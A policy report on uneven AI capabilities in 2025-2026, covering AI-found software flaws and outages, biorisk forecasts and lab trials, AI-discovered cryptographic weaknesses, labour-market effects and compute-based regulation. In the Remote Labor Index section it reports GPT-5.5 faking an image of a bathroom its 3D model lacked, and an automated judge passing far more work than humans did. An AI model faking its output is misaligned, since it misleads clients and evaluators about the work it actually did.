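Four weeks later, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, lost the use of an internal network that its staff use to share classified information. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted three days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to restart properly after PHP patches. Several other sources gave CBS News the same explanation (*National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*).

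The NSA's outage was one of many that month. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list the others:

- On November 11, Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed around the world. The company blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had started installing in the summer, and said AI was not the cause.
- On November 13, a fault in a Federal Aviation Administration network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years.
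- On November 16, a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and United Airlines had an outage of its own.
- On November 17, the same day as the NSA outage, a faulty internal update disrupted Apple's services and a technical problem affected Marriott's website.

The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or that an attacker caused them. A separate cyberattack breached an unclassified CIA system, but it is not clear who was responsible. Only the NSA's outage has a well-supported link to flaws that AI helped to find, although many people wondered at the time whether AI had caused everything on the list.

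The NSA case is still informative, because the agency has far more security expertise than a typical hospital or town council. Organizations normally test a patch before installing it widely, to make sure it doesn't break anything. If attackers can turn a published fix into an attack within days, waiting becomes more dangerous, which gives organizations a reason to skip some testing. More of them will then break their own systems. Responding faster is therefore not always better, and a hospital may reasonably prefer a small risk of attack to a larger risk of shutting down its own records system.

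Lewis thinks there are already too many flaws for patching to make networks secure, and that governments should instead deter attackers by disrupting and punishing them. Organizations can also limit the damage without repairing every flaw. Anthropic recommends measures such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed logs, because they help even when a patch is late. This advice is old, and an organization could have followed it in 2023 without forecasting AI's abilities.

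### Warning or blind spot?

The hacking case supports the hopeful view, that uneven progress helps societies adapt, in some important ways. AI improved sharply in one field, specialists measured the change, and the company that built the model told officials before it told the public. Finance ministers could spend much of a week on this one danger, which would have been harder if AI had become equally good at biological weapons and financial fraud in the same month. Large companies then used the extra time to fix thousands of flaws. In June, Epoch AI noted that the general release of GPT-5.5 had not led to a cyber catastrophe, although safeguards and luck may have helped.

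But for open-source software, the response time was longer than the warning time. The restricted release gave defenders roughly 4 to 7 months before they could expect a comparable open-weight model. After more than five months, most of the first reported flaws still had no known patch. If defenders had started in December 2025, when AISI published its trend, they would have had almost four more months. That might have been enough for a well-funded programme, but not for volunteers who could only fix the flaws a few at a time.

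The evidence for a blind spot is strongest among financial officials, who had a public sign and mostly overlooked it. The evidence that uneven progress caused the blind spot is much weaker. Officials can overlook another agency's report whether or not AI progress is uneven, and AISI's faster estimate was internal because of a decision about publication. Publishing it in February would have had few drawbacks and given institutions a better idea of how fast AI hacking ability was growing, though most of them had done nothing about the slower estimate.

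Uneven progress did cause a different problem. AI became very good at finding flaws and building attacks before it became equally good at repairing software safely. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them. This gap could do harm even when nobody overlooked the flaws, because maintainers received the reports but had too few people to fix them. If AI had improved as quickly at testing and installing repairs, the backlog would probably be smaller, but people would still have to decide which repairs to trust.

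## What do biology and cryptography add?

Specialists had measured AI's progress in hacking for years, but defenders still didn't have enough people to fix the flaws it found. Biology and cryptography are useful comparisons because warning and the ability to respond differed in each. In biology, AI passed an important test years earlier than experts expected, but somebody still has to do the laboratory work. In cryptography, the public got little warning that AI had become dangerous, but a defence already existed because governments had spent years preparing for a different threat.

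### A forecast that was out of date on publication

For its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median specialist put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Over ten years, the chance of such an epidemic would be 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one.

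The test came from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. Its 322 questions are about what to do when an experiment has gone wrong, which people usually learn from colleagues and their own mistakes rather than from textbooks. Virologists who answered questions in their own specialities, with internet access, got about 22% right. OpenAI's o3 got about 44%.

Most of the specialists expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already done so in April 2025, before the study came out in July.

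This looks like the missed forecasts in mathematics, but here the forecasters had also said in advance what the result would mean for the risk. That should have made the early result easier to act on. The risk had not necessarily risen to 1.5%, because that estimate assumed AI would gain the other abilities too. Since AI passed the test at least five years early, the specialists may have been wrong about how soon AI would become dangerous, or about how well troubleshooting questions measure danger.

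### Why two companies acted without proof

Anthropic and OpenAI both took precautions before establishing how much their models could help people make biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, including classifiers to block requests for help with biological and other weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model. Its policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer clearly rule it out. OpenAI took a similar step in July with ChatGPT agent. It treated the system as highly capable in biology while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

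Part of Anthropic's evidence was a controlled trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. The trial scored only the written plans and did not test whether anyone could have carried them out.

A simple calculation shows why acting under this much uncertainty can make sense. Let p be the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, H the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and C the cost of the safeguards, including the legitimate scientists they obstruct. The safeguards are worth having if

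p × H > C

If the harm would be a hundred times the cost of the protections, a 1% chance of harm is enough to justify them. Waiting for proof would mean waiting until that chance was close to 100%. The companies also needed time to make the protections work, and Anthropic argued that adopting them early would let it learn from experience and improve them.

The precaution was voluntary, covered only the two companies' own models, and didn't prevent the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers.

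### From the test to the laboratory bench

The best evidence on whether AI helps people with practical laboratory work comes from a randomized trial that the research organization Active Site ran between June and August 2025. Active Site assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models as they attempted five laboratory tasks that resembled stages of work with viruses.

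| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core series of tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Almost nobody in either group completed the series. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The uncertainty ranged from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large benefit in mid-2025, but not against a moderate one.

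Novices gained much more on work they could do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 study, novices who used AI were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The AI models often scored even higher on their own, which suggests that the novices weren't getting everything they could out of them.

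AI improved novices' answers about fourfold and their plans about two and a half times, but their laboratory work by perhaps 40%. The studies used different tasks and models, so the exact ratios don't mean much. But the pattern supports the suspicion that a written test, even one about practical problems, overstates what a novice could do with AI's help. A troubleshooting question describes the problem clearly, whereas a novice in a laboratory may not notice that anything has gone wrong, or may describe it to the AI badly.

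In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters predicted the trial's results better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together. They also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the likelihood of an outbreak would double rather than rise fivefold, presumably because laboratory skill is only one of the obstacles an attacker faces.

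One experiment changed these forecasts more usefully than another benchmark score could have, because it tested the step that people disagreed about. But its results will soon be out of date, since the models it used are already more than a year old. Its participants were also novices, for whom practical work is the last bottleneck. Trained biologists can already do that work, so AI's weakness at it may not hold back the people most capable of doing harm.

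### How governments used the time

The need for physical work gives institutions time. Cells take days to grow however good the model is, and buying equipment and materials takes money and leaves records. But how much time institutions get depends on how much of the work still requires hands-on training. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, finds that automated laboratories and "cloud labs", which run experiments for customers remotely, are making years of such training less necessary. It says fully automated research without human supervision may be possible within a decade. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, also describes biological work as increasingly automated.

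Automation could also remove an unplanned safeguard, since a technician preparing a suspicious experiment may ask what it is for. A robot will run the experiment unless someone has built in a check. NTI therefore wants safeguards designed into automated systems instead of relying on people to notice harmful work.

Governments can also intervene at the physical steps. Anyone who wants a particular stretch of DNA usually orders it from a company, which can check the sequence against a list of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. The specialists in the institute's 2025 study thought that making this screening mandatory, together with safeguards on AI models, would cut the risk from 1.5% a year to 0.4%, almost its original level.

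Governments were slow to require screening. A White House framework was due to make federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that screened their orders, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, with better enforcement. They had not produced a new version by the August deadline. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, eight months after o3 matched the virologists, but the European Parliament and the member states must approve them before they take effect.

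The difficulty of lab work therefore provided some real protection in 2025, when novices with the best available AI still mostly failed at the bench. But it is false comfort if officials assume that trial's result will hold for later AI. Screening takes years to legislate and install, and it would be most valuable once AI or automation had removed the need for laboratory skill. A government that waited for a trial to show that AI gave novices a large benefit would start work on screening at about the time it needed to be in place.

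### What the cryptography announcements disclosed

Cryptography protects bank logins, private messages and software updates. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, one of the oldest systems still in use, relies on the difficulty of finding which two large prime numbers someone multiplied together. No one has proved that such problems are hard. People believe they are because good mathematicians have tried to solve them for decades and failed. That failure is weaker evidence once AI is better at mathematics than most of the people who tried.

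There were public signs in the months before December 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 28 | Anthropic publishes two attacks on cryptographic systems, developed with its Mythos model |
| Early November | Google DeepMind's work on 1024-bit RSA becomes public |
| November 30 | Anthropic publishes a theoretical quantum attack on newer encryption standards |
| December 2 | The NSA calls for an immediate speed-up in replacing older encryption |
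| December 3 | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirms a new discovery |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement |

One of the July attacks was on HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Anthropic reports that the attack halved HAWK's effective key size. Each extra bit of key doubles an attacker's work, so cutting an effective key from 128 bits to 64, for example, divides that work by about 18 billion billion. But HAWK was only a candidate in a competition to choose new standards, so the attack put no working system at risk. The other attack was on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green judged the two results very different in quality.

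In the November work, Google DeepMind's AI agents and cryptographers made it cheaper to forge signatures with 1024-bit RSA keys and to work out the secret primes behind them. Keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. The US standards agency, NIST, had told federal agencies to stop signing with 1024-bit keys after 2013. Some people were still using them in 2026, which shows how long old cryptography survives after a better version is available.

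In December, the NSA told the owners and suppliers of the most sensitive US government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption, explaining that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. In a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA added that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". A day later, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and unrelated to the paper that Anthropic had published that Monday. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

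In the joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government. They did not name the affected systems, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Without those dates, outsiders can't work out how much warning the government had. The separate discoveries are a reason for urgency, since a third developer could also find such weaknesses.

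In their statement, the US agencies link the threat directly to AI's success with unsolved mathematical problems. This is a good example of how people can use AI's strength in one area to foresee danger in another. Anyone who knew that encryption depends on hard mathematics had reason to worry as soon as AI began solving famous problems, months before the NSA's announcement.

### A defence built for a different threat

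The response could begin at once because replacement encryption standards already existed. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, so NIST began searching for replacements in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* explains that the standards are meant to withstand quantum computers. They also help against the weaknesses that AI found because, according to the joint statement, they rely on different mathematics.

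If nobody had worried about quantum computers, the search for new standards would have started only after these discoveries, in December 2026. At the pace of NIST's search, it would have finished in about 2034, although the urgency and help from AI would probably have sped it up. Instead, Anthropic and OpenAI moved their switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, and they plan to finish critical systems sooner. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic, and that automatic updates would extend it to many more people.

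Defenders against AI hacking have no equivalent to those updates, because maintainers have to fix thousands of separate software flaws one at a time. With encryption, one new standard can replace a weak one in many products, and a few browser and cloud companies can switch a large share of the world's traffic to it. The remaining 30% in Britain is likely to be harder to switch, because it presumably includes more old equipment and software that don't update automatically.

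Even a fast switch can't protect everything. According to the NSA's advisory, which Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reproduces in part, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. The mathematician Michele Mosca has a rule for judging whether a switch will come in time. Let x be the number of years the information must stay secret, y the years the switch will take and z the years until somebody can break the old encryption. Some information will be exposed if

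x + y > z

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, switching to new encryption will take 3, and an attacker will be able to break the old encryption in 8. The hospital is already late, because 10 plus 3 is more than 8. Any records an eavesdropper copied in the past two years, or copies during the three-year switch, will become readable while they are still sensitive. Finishing the switch tomorrow would protect future records but not those already copied. When information must stay secret for a long time, the response has to start well before an attack is possible.

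The new standards avoided the weaknesses partly by luck, since their designers were guarding against quantum computers. AI may yet find serious flaws in the new standards too. The attack on HAWK showed that it could do this to a candidate system, and Anthropic's paper of November 30 described a theoretical attack on the new standards. The NCSC concluded that this research did not threaten post-quantum cryptography (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). NIST (2026) also assessed the research and remained confident in its standards. Green had argued in July that this was about the best time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world was already changing its encryption and could learn which new systems to trust. Green's argument holds only if some hard problems remain hard for AI.

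The safest response is therefore to make encryption easy to replace. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls this "crypto-agility" and reports that the NSA urged it alongside the switch to quantum-resistant methods. A crypto-agile system can change its encryption method without being rebuilt, so its owner doesn't have to guess which method AI will break next and can respond faster when an unforeseen threat appears.

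People disagree about whether the secrecy is helping. The companies have good reason to withhold their methods, because publishing them would help attackers before most organizations have switched. But a hospital or town council with a small budget also needs to know which of its systems to fix first. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that panic makes a large upgrade more expensive. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, and to make NIST its public voice instead of the NSA. Official advice also differs on speed. The NSA wants the switch on its networks to accelerate immediately, while the NCSC has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important systems and insists that it isn't optional.

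Some biological defences could play the same part as the post-quantum standards. The protective equipment and vaccines that Toner suggested, along with monitoring for new diseases, also help against natural epidemics, so the case for them doesn't depend on forecasting AI correctly. But in August 2025, a month after the institute published its study of biological risk, the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. mRNA vaccines are among the quickest kinds to adapt, but the department argued that they protected poorly against infections such as flu and COVID-19.

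## Has uneven progress given workers and students time to adjust?

An attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, but an employer usually has to reorganize work around it first. AI's weak areas should therefore give people the most time to adjust when it comes to jobs. Morris and colleagues hypothesize that very uneven AI will mostly complement workers, making their labour more valuable, because people still have an advantage wherever AI is weak. More even AI, they suggest, might have little effect on jobs until it became better value than human labour, and then replace whole jobs quickly. They don't test this hypothesis. If it is right, workers would have reason to worry even during a long period of little change, because they couldn't tell from it whether their jobs were safe or about to be replaced.

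### How a weakness can make a worker more valuable

Many forecasts of job losses start with a job's exposure to AI, which is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas complains that when people hear that a job is 80% exposed, they picture 80% of it disappearing. That would make sense if the tasks were independent, but in many jobs every task must go well, as in the O-ring production that Coey described, so the quality of the whole is the product of the quality of each task. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb work out what happens when a machine takes over some of the tasks and the worker spends the time saved on the others.

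Suppose a job has n tasks and the worker divides h hours equally among them. If a is the quality that one hour produces, each task has quality a × h/n. When AI takes over k of the tasks at quality θ, output becomes

θᵏ × [a × h/(n − k)]ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For example, suppose a job has four tasks and a 40-hour week, and spending ten hours on a task gives a quality of 1. Suppose also that AI does each task exactly as well as the worker used to.

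| Tasks AI does | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 1.33 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | no worker | no worker | 1 |

In the model, the worker becomes four times as productive once AI does three of the job's four tasks, although a checklist would show the job as 75% gone. To replace that worker without losing output, AI would have to do the last task four times as well as the worker originally did, or be cheap enough for the firm to run four copies. AI's work on the first task it takes over only has to be at least 42% as good as the worker's for output to rise. The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. The model exaggerates the benefit by assuming that twice the time on a task gives twice the quality, which is true of few tasks.

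Higher productivity doesn't guarantee more jobs. If each worker produces four times as much, a firm needs half as many workers when lower prices double its sales, and 50% more when they increase sales sixfold. Wages and employment can also move in opposite directions. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes an accounting clerk whose routine bookkeeping is taken over by software. The clerk still handles unusual cases and clients, so the job becomes more demanding, and pay may rise while fewer people qualify for the job. Those who no longer qualify are likely to be the least experienced.

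The number of tasks in a job matters too. Imas points out that a firm has little reason to spend $10 million automating one task if it must still employ somebody for the other 19, but a strong reason if that task is the last one left. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who score much higher on exposure to AI. A reader of the essay replied that this would make job losses very abrupt in jobs with many tasks, because workers would become more and more valuable until AI could do nearly all their tasks, and then firms would invest in automation all at once.

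That is close to Morris and colleagues' hypothesis, and other economic models have similar implications. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, assumes that doing one task makes people better at related ones. Under that assumption, automating the first few tasks changes little, because workers keep doing some of them to stay in practice, but automating the rest changes a lot. In Demirer, Horton and colleagues' *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the gains come from AI doing several steps in a row without handing the work back to a person, so the gains don't rise in proportion to AI's quality.

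History suggests that even a narrow job can last longer than these models imply. Connecting telephone calls was a very narrow job, but Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, found that it was tied to nearly everything else the American telephone company AT&T did. AT&T could begin to automate it only after adapting both the technology and the firm.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months

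Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to test whether AI could finish a whole job (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Its 240 projects range from architecture and animation to data analysis. Most came from freelancers who sold the researchers work they had already done. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

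An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. A person then compares its work with the professional's and decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still not be good enough. The main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

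| Best result reported | Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026, before the July update | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some people took the first figure as reassurance. *Beyond the Hype*, a post from the United Nations University, said that readers who feared AI would be "eating our digital lunch" were wrong. In mid-2026 Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a Scale AI researcher who had worked on the index, told an audience of personnel managers, "I wouldn't expect to see a rapid jump." Sehwag also advised them to base decisions on current evidence instead of projections, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*.

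That was good advice for a manager deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised that week, but not for one planning next year's hiring, because the best rate almost quadrupled in the July update and then more than doubled again by November. The mistake was easy to make because the index had risen by less than two percentage points in more than six months.

Weak testing may have hidden some of the progress. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, for the July results, each agent had more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticize its drafts. Better tools probably don't explain all of the rise, since Claude Opus 4.8 had the same ones and scored only 8.3%. Fable 5 had a larger budget, $150 per project instead of $50, but it also cost more to run. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable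 5.2* page listed the previous version, Fable 5.1, at 17.9%, so most of the last jump came with a single new release.

To see why a jump like that matters to freelancers, suppose a client can either pay a freelancer $200, or first spend $50 on an AI attempt and $20 on checking it, and hire the freelancer only if the AI fails.

| Chance that the AI succeeds | Average cost of trying AI first |
|---|---|
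| 2.5% | $265 |
| 17.9% | $234 |
| 41.3% | $187 |

With invented prices for the AI attempt and the check, trying AI first starts to save clients money at a success rate of 35%. Below that rate, sensible clients go straight to freelancers, who lose no work even while AI improves sevenfold. Above it, freelancers lose about two commissions in five, although each client saves only $13 a project. Other prices would move the break-even point, but any such calculation has one, and it is the mechanism behind the long quiet period that Morris and colleagues describe.

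The index covers only part of remote work, so its 41% isn't the share of remote work that AI can now do. It leaves out projects that involve dealing with other people, physical work, and work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine marketing. AI also still fails on most of the projects, and a client can't easily predict which. On the index, unlike in software, projects that take people longer are no harder for AI. It can finish some digital art in minutes but can't transcribe music. Clients also can't safely leave the checking to AI. The researchers' automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model didn't contain.

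In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by contrast, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found little sign of sudden jumps in AI's performance on narrow groups of tasks. They had experienced workers grade AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 to above 70% in the summer of 2025. If the trend continues, its success rate on most text-based tasks will reach 88% to 97% by 2030, with success meaning only that the work is minimally sufficient.

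The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns tasks and the other whole projects. One failed task can spoil a project, just as one gap spoils a mathematical proof, so steady gains on each task can produce a sudden jump in how often AI completes whole projects. Workers who follow progress task by task can therefore get years of notice, while those who wait until AI can complete whole projects may get months.

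### What national figures hide

US unemployment fell by a tenth of a point to 4.0% in November 2026, but employers also cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) explains that the rate fell because the workforce shrank by about 178,000, since people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. These figures don't show how much AI contributed to the job losses or the lower unemployment rate.

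The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The count covers only announced layoffs, so it leaves out jobs that firms never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The monthly figures are erratic, too. Another firm's count fell from a record 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October.

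Even real losses on this scale would hardly affect a national unemployment rate. In a workforce of 100 million, 200,000 job losses would raise the rate by 0.2 percentage points, and some of those people would soon find other work. Job gains elsewhere also hide losses. Goldman estimates that construction jobs linked to data centres are 319,000 above their normal trend, more than all the layoffs in its count. But the losses are in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, and few laid-off designers can become electricians. The construction work also ends when the buildings are finished.

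In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread displacement across the economy. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap for young workers has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025.

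Critics offered other explanations, including interest rates, overhiring by technology companies and distortions left by the pandemic, according to Fortune (2026). The timing fits either AI or interest rates, because ChatGPT came out in late 2022, when rates were also rising. The lack of a gap among older workers also fits either explanation, since a firm that needs to save money for any reason often stops hiring before it fires anyone. The steady widening of the gap is harder for the critics to explain, because the effects of the pandemic or overhiring should fade. AI is probably part of the cause, but the 19% doesn't measure AI's effect alone.

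If AI is the cause, the pattern fits the linked-tasks model, in which AI takes over the simpler tasks, experienced workers concentrate on the rest, and firms need fewer beginners. The same AI can complement a senior programmer and replace a junior one, so a study that averaged the two groups might show no effect.

Experienced workers are less likely than beginners to be affected, but the effects are worse for those who are. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers displaced from jobs exposed to AI take about five weeks longer to find new ones, and that those aged 35 and over are hit hardest.

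The calm may also depend on the economy. Goldman expects AI to displace about one worker in 11, and its economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically put off automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do so again, layoffs from several years of AI progress could come in a single recession, when other employers aren't hiring.

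### Students are leaving computing

Students have reacted to AI's strength in programming faster than most institutions. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Computing lost 18% of its undergraduates over two years, so the fall in the second year was nearly twice that in the first.

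Students' choices have probably changed more than the 12% fall in enrolment suggests, because enrolment includes everyone already on a course. With four equal year groups, if only the entering class shrank, it would have to shrink by almost half to cut total enrolment by 12%. Some existing students have probably also switched subjects. The data don't include students' reasons, but journalists blame AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs.

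This seems to support the hopeful view that uneven progress gives people time to adjust. AI became strong in one visible area, its effects appeared in one part of the labour market, and the people with the most to lose changed their plans. If AI had improved equally at everything, it would have given students no reason to prefer one subject to another.

It is harder to say whether students are choosing well, because a degree takes about four years. Students who began one in autumn 2022 chose it before ChatGPT existed and graduated in 2026, into the worst market for young programmers since the researchers began tracking the gap. Those who avoided computing in autumn 2026 were predicting the job market of 2030 from evidence about the AI of 2025 and 2026. That evidence may go out of date well before they graduate, since the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year.

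Some of the alternatives to computing look no safer for students. Goldman already sees AI reducing employment in marketing and graphic design. Practical trades look safer, for the reasons Toner gave about physical work, but they may not stay that way. Anthropic reports that the score on a simulated robotics test rose from 27.6% for Fable 5.1 to 64.9% for Fable 5.2. A simulated test is very different from rewiring an old house, but robots could improve further in the four years before a new student starts work.

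The evidence also concerns beginners more than the occupation as a whole. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, notes that employment of older software developers has stayed fairly stable or grown. Those who stayed in computing could do well if firms still need experienced developers in the 2030s and far fewer people have trained. If AI can do most of the work by then, the students who left will have been right about computing, but their new fields may soon face the same problem. Nobody can tell from AI's current weaknesses which ones will remain in 2030, so students can hedge by combining subjects or choosing work with many linked tasks.

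### Who used the time?

Workers did gain time to adjust. Four years after ChatGPT came out, AI hasn't caused widespread displacement in the United States. It's unclear how much of this is due to AI's weak areas, because slow adoption would have the same effect, and only 25% of American workplaces were using AI in Goldman's latest figures. The best sign that the weak areas matter is that experienced workers have kept their jobs even in occupations where employment of young people is falling.

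Firms have used the time mainly for their own benefit. In a survey of 200 heads of personnel cited by HCAMag, respondents expected to move roughly 23% of their workforce into new roles because of AI agents. Not hiring beginners saves money now but could leave firms short of experienced staff later. If people learn the difficult parts of a job by doing the easy parts, as *Workflows and Automation* assumes, a firm that gives all the easy parts to AI will face this shortage unless it pays beginners to learn or AI has replaced the experienced staff too.

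Government retraining doesn't suit the people AI has affected so far. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) examines programmes under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main US retraining law, and notes that exposure to AI is concentrated in highly paid fields where these programmes rarely place people. Congress passed the law in 2014 and didn't design it for 23-year-old computing graduates who haven't found a first job.

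Universities have had the clearest signal, from their own applicants, but they can't design a four-year course around a list of things AI does badly, because the list would be out of date before the first class graduated. They can make it easier to change subject late, and add paid work to degrees so that students gain some of the experience employers no longer provide.

Governments would help most by not waiting for the national unemployment rate to rise. They could decide now that extra help with wages, training or first jobs will begin when employment of young people in exposed occupations falls behind that of their peers by a set amount. Published data have shown that gap widening since August 2025. The national rate may not move until a recession, when the help would have to reach everyone at once.

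## How have regulators dealt with uneven capabilities?

Employment policy would be doing something new if it started helping young workers when a published figure crossed a threshold, but rules for AI developers already use triggers like this. A rule's trigger determines which of AI's strong areas it covers. Legislators have mostly chosen among four triggers: the amount of computing used in training, ability in a named field, an incident, and a request to release a model.

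| Rule | What brings a model or company under it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the European Commission | Law; duties for these models began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Law since January 2026 |
| White House Accord | Signing it, as six companies did | Voluntary; signed September 29 |
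| FRONTIER Act | Checks by independent organizations | Revised bill, not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Bill, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government tests before internal or external use | Discussion draft |

### Training compute

A developer can estimate how many calculations a training run will need before starting it, so regulators can use a compute threshold to learn of a model before it is trained. The AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Regulators also don't have to predict what the model will be good at, so the law would already cover a large model that turned out to have a dangerous skill nobody had thought to test.

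But compute has become a poor guide to ability. On December 4, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that this figure includes reinforcement learning. SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, so its threshold is comparable. The law requires developers to publish a report when they release a model above that threshold, and most of the year's Claude models fell below it.

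A reply to backslashN notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded SB 53's compute threshold. One such model is enough to make its developer subject to the law, so Anthropic doesn't escape it altogether. The gap matters more for a company whose best model falls just under the threshold.

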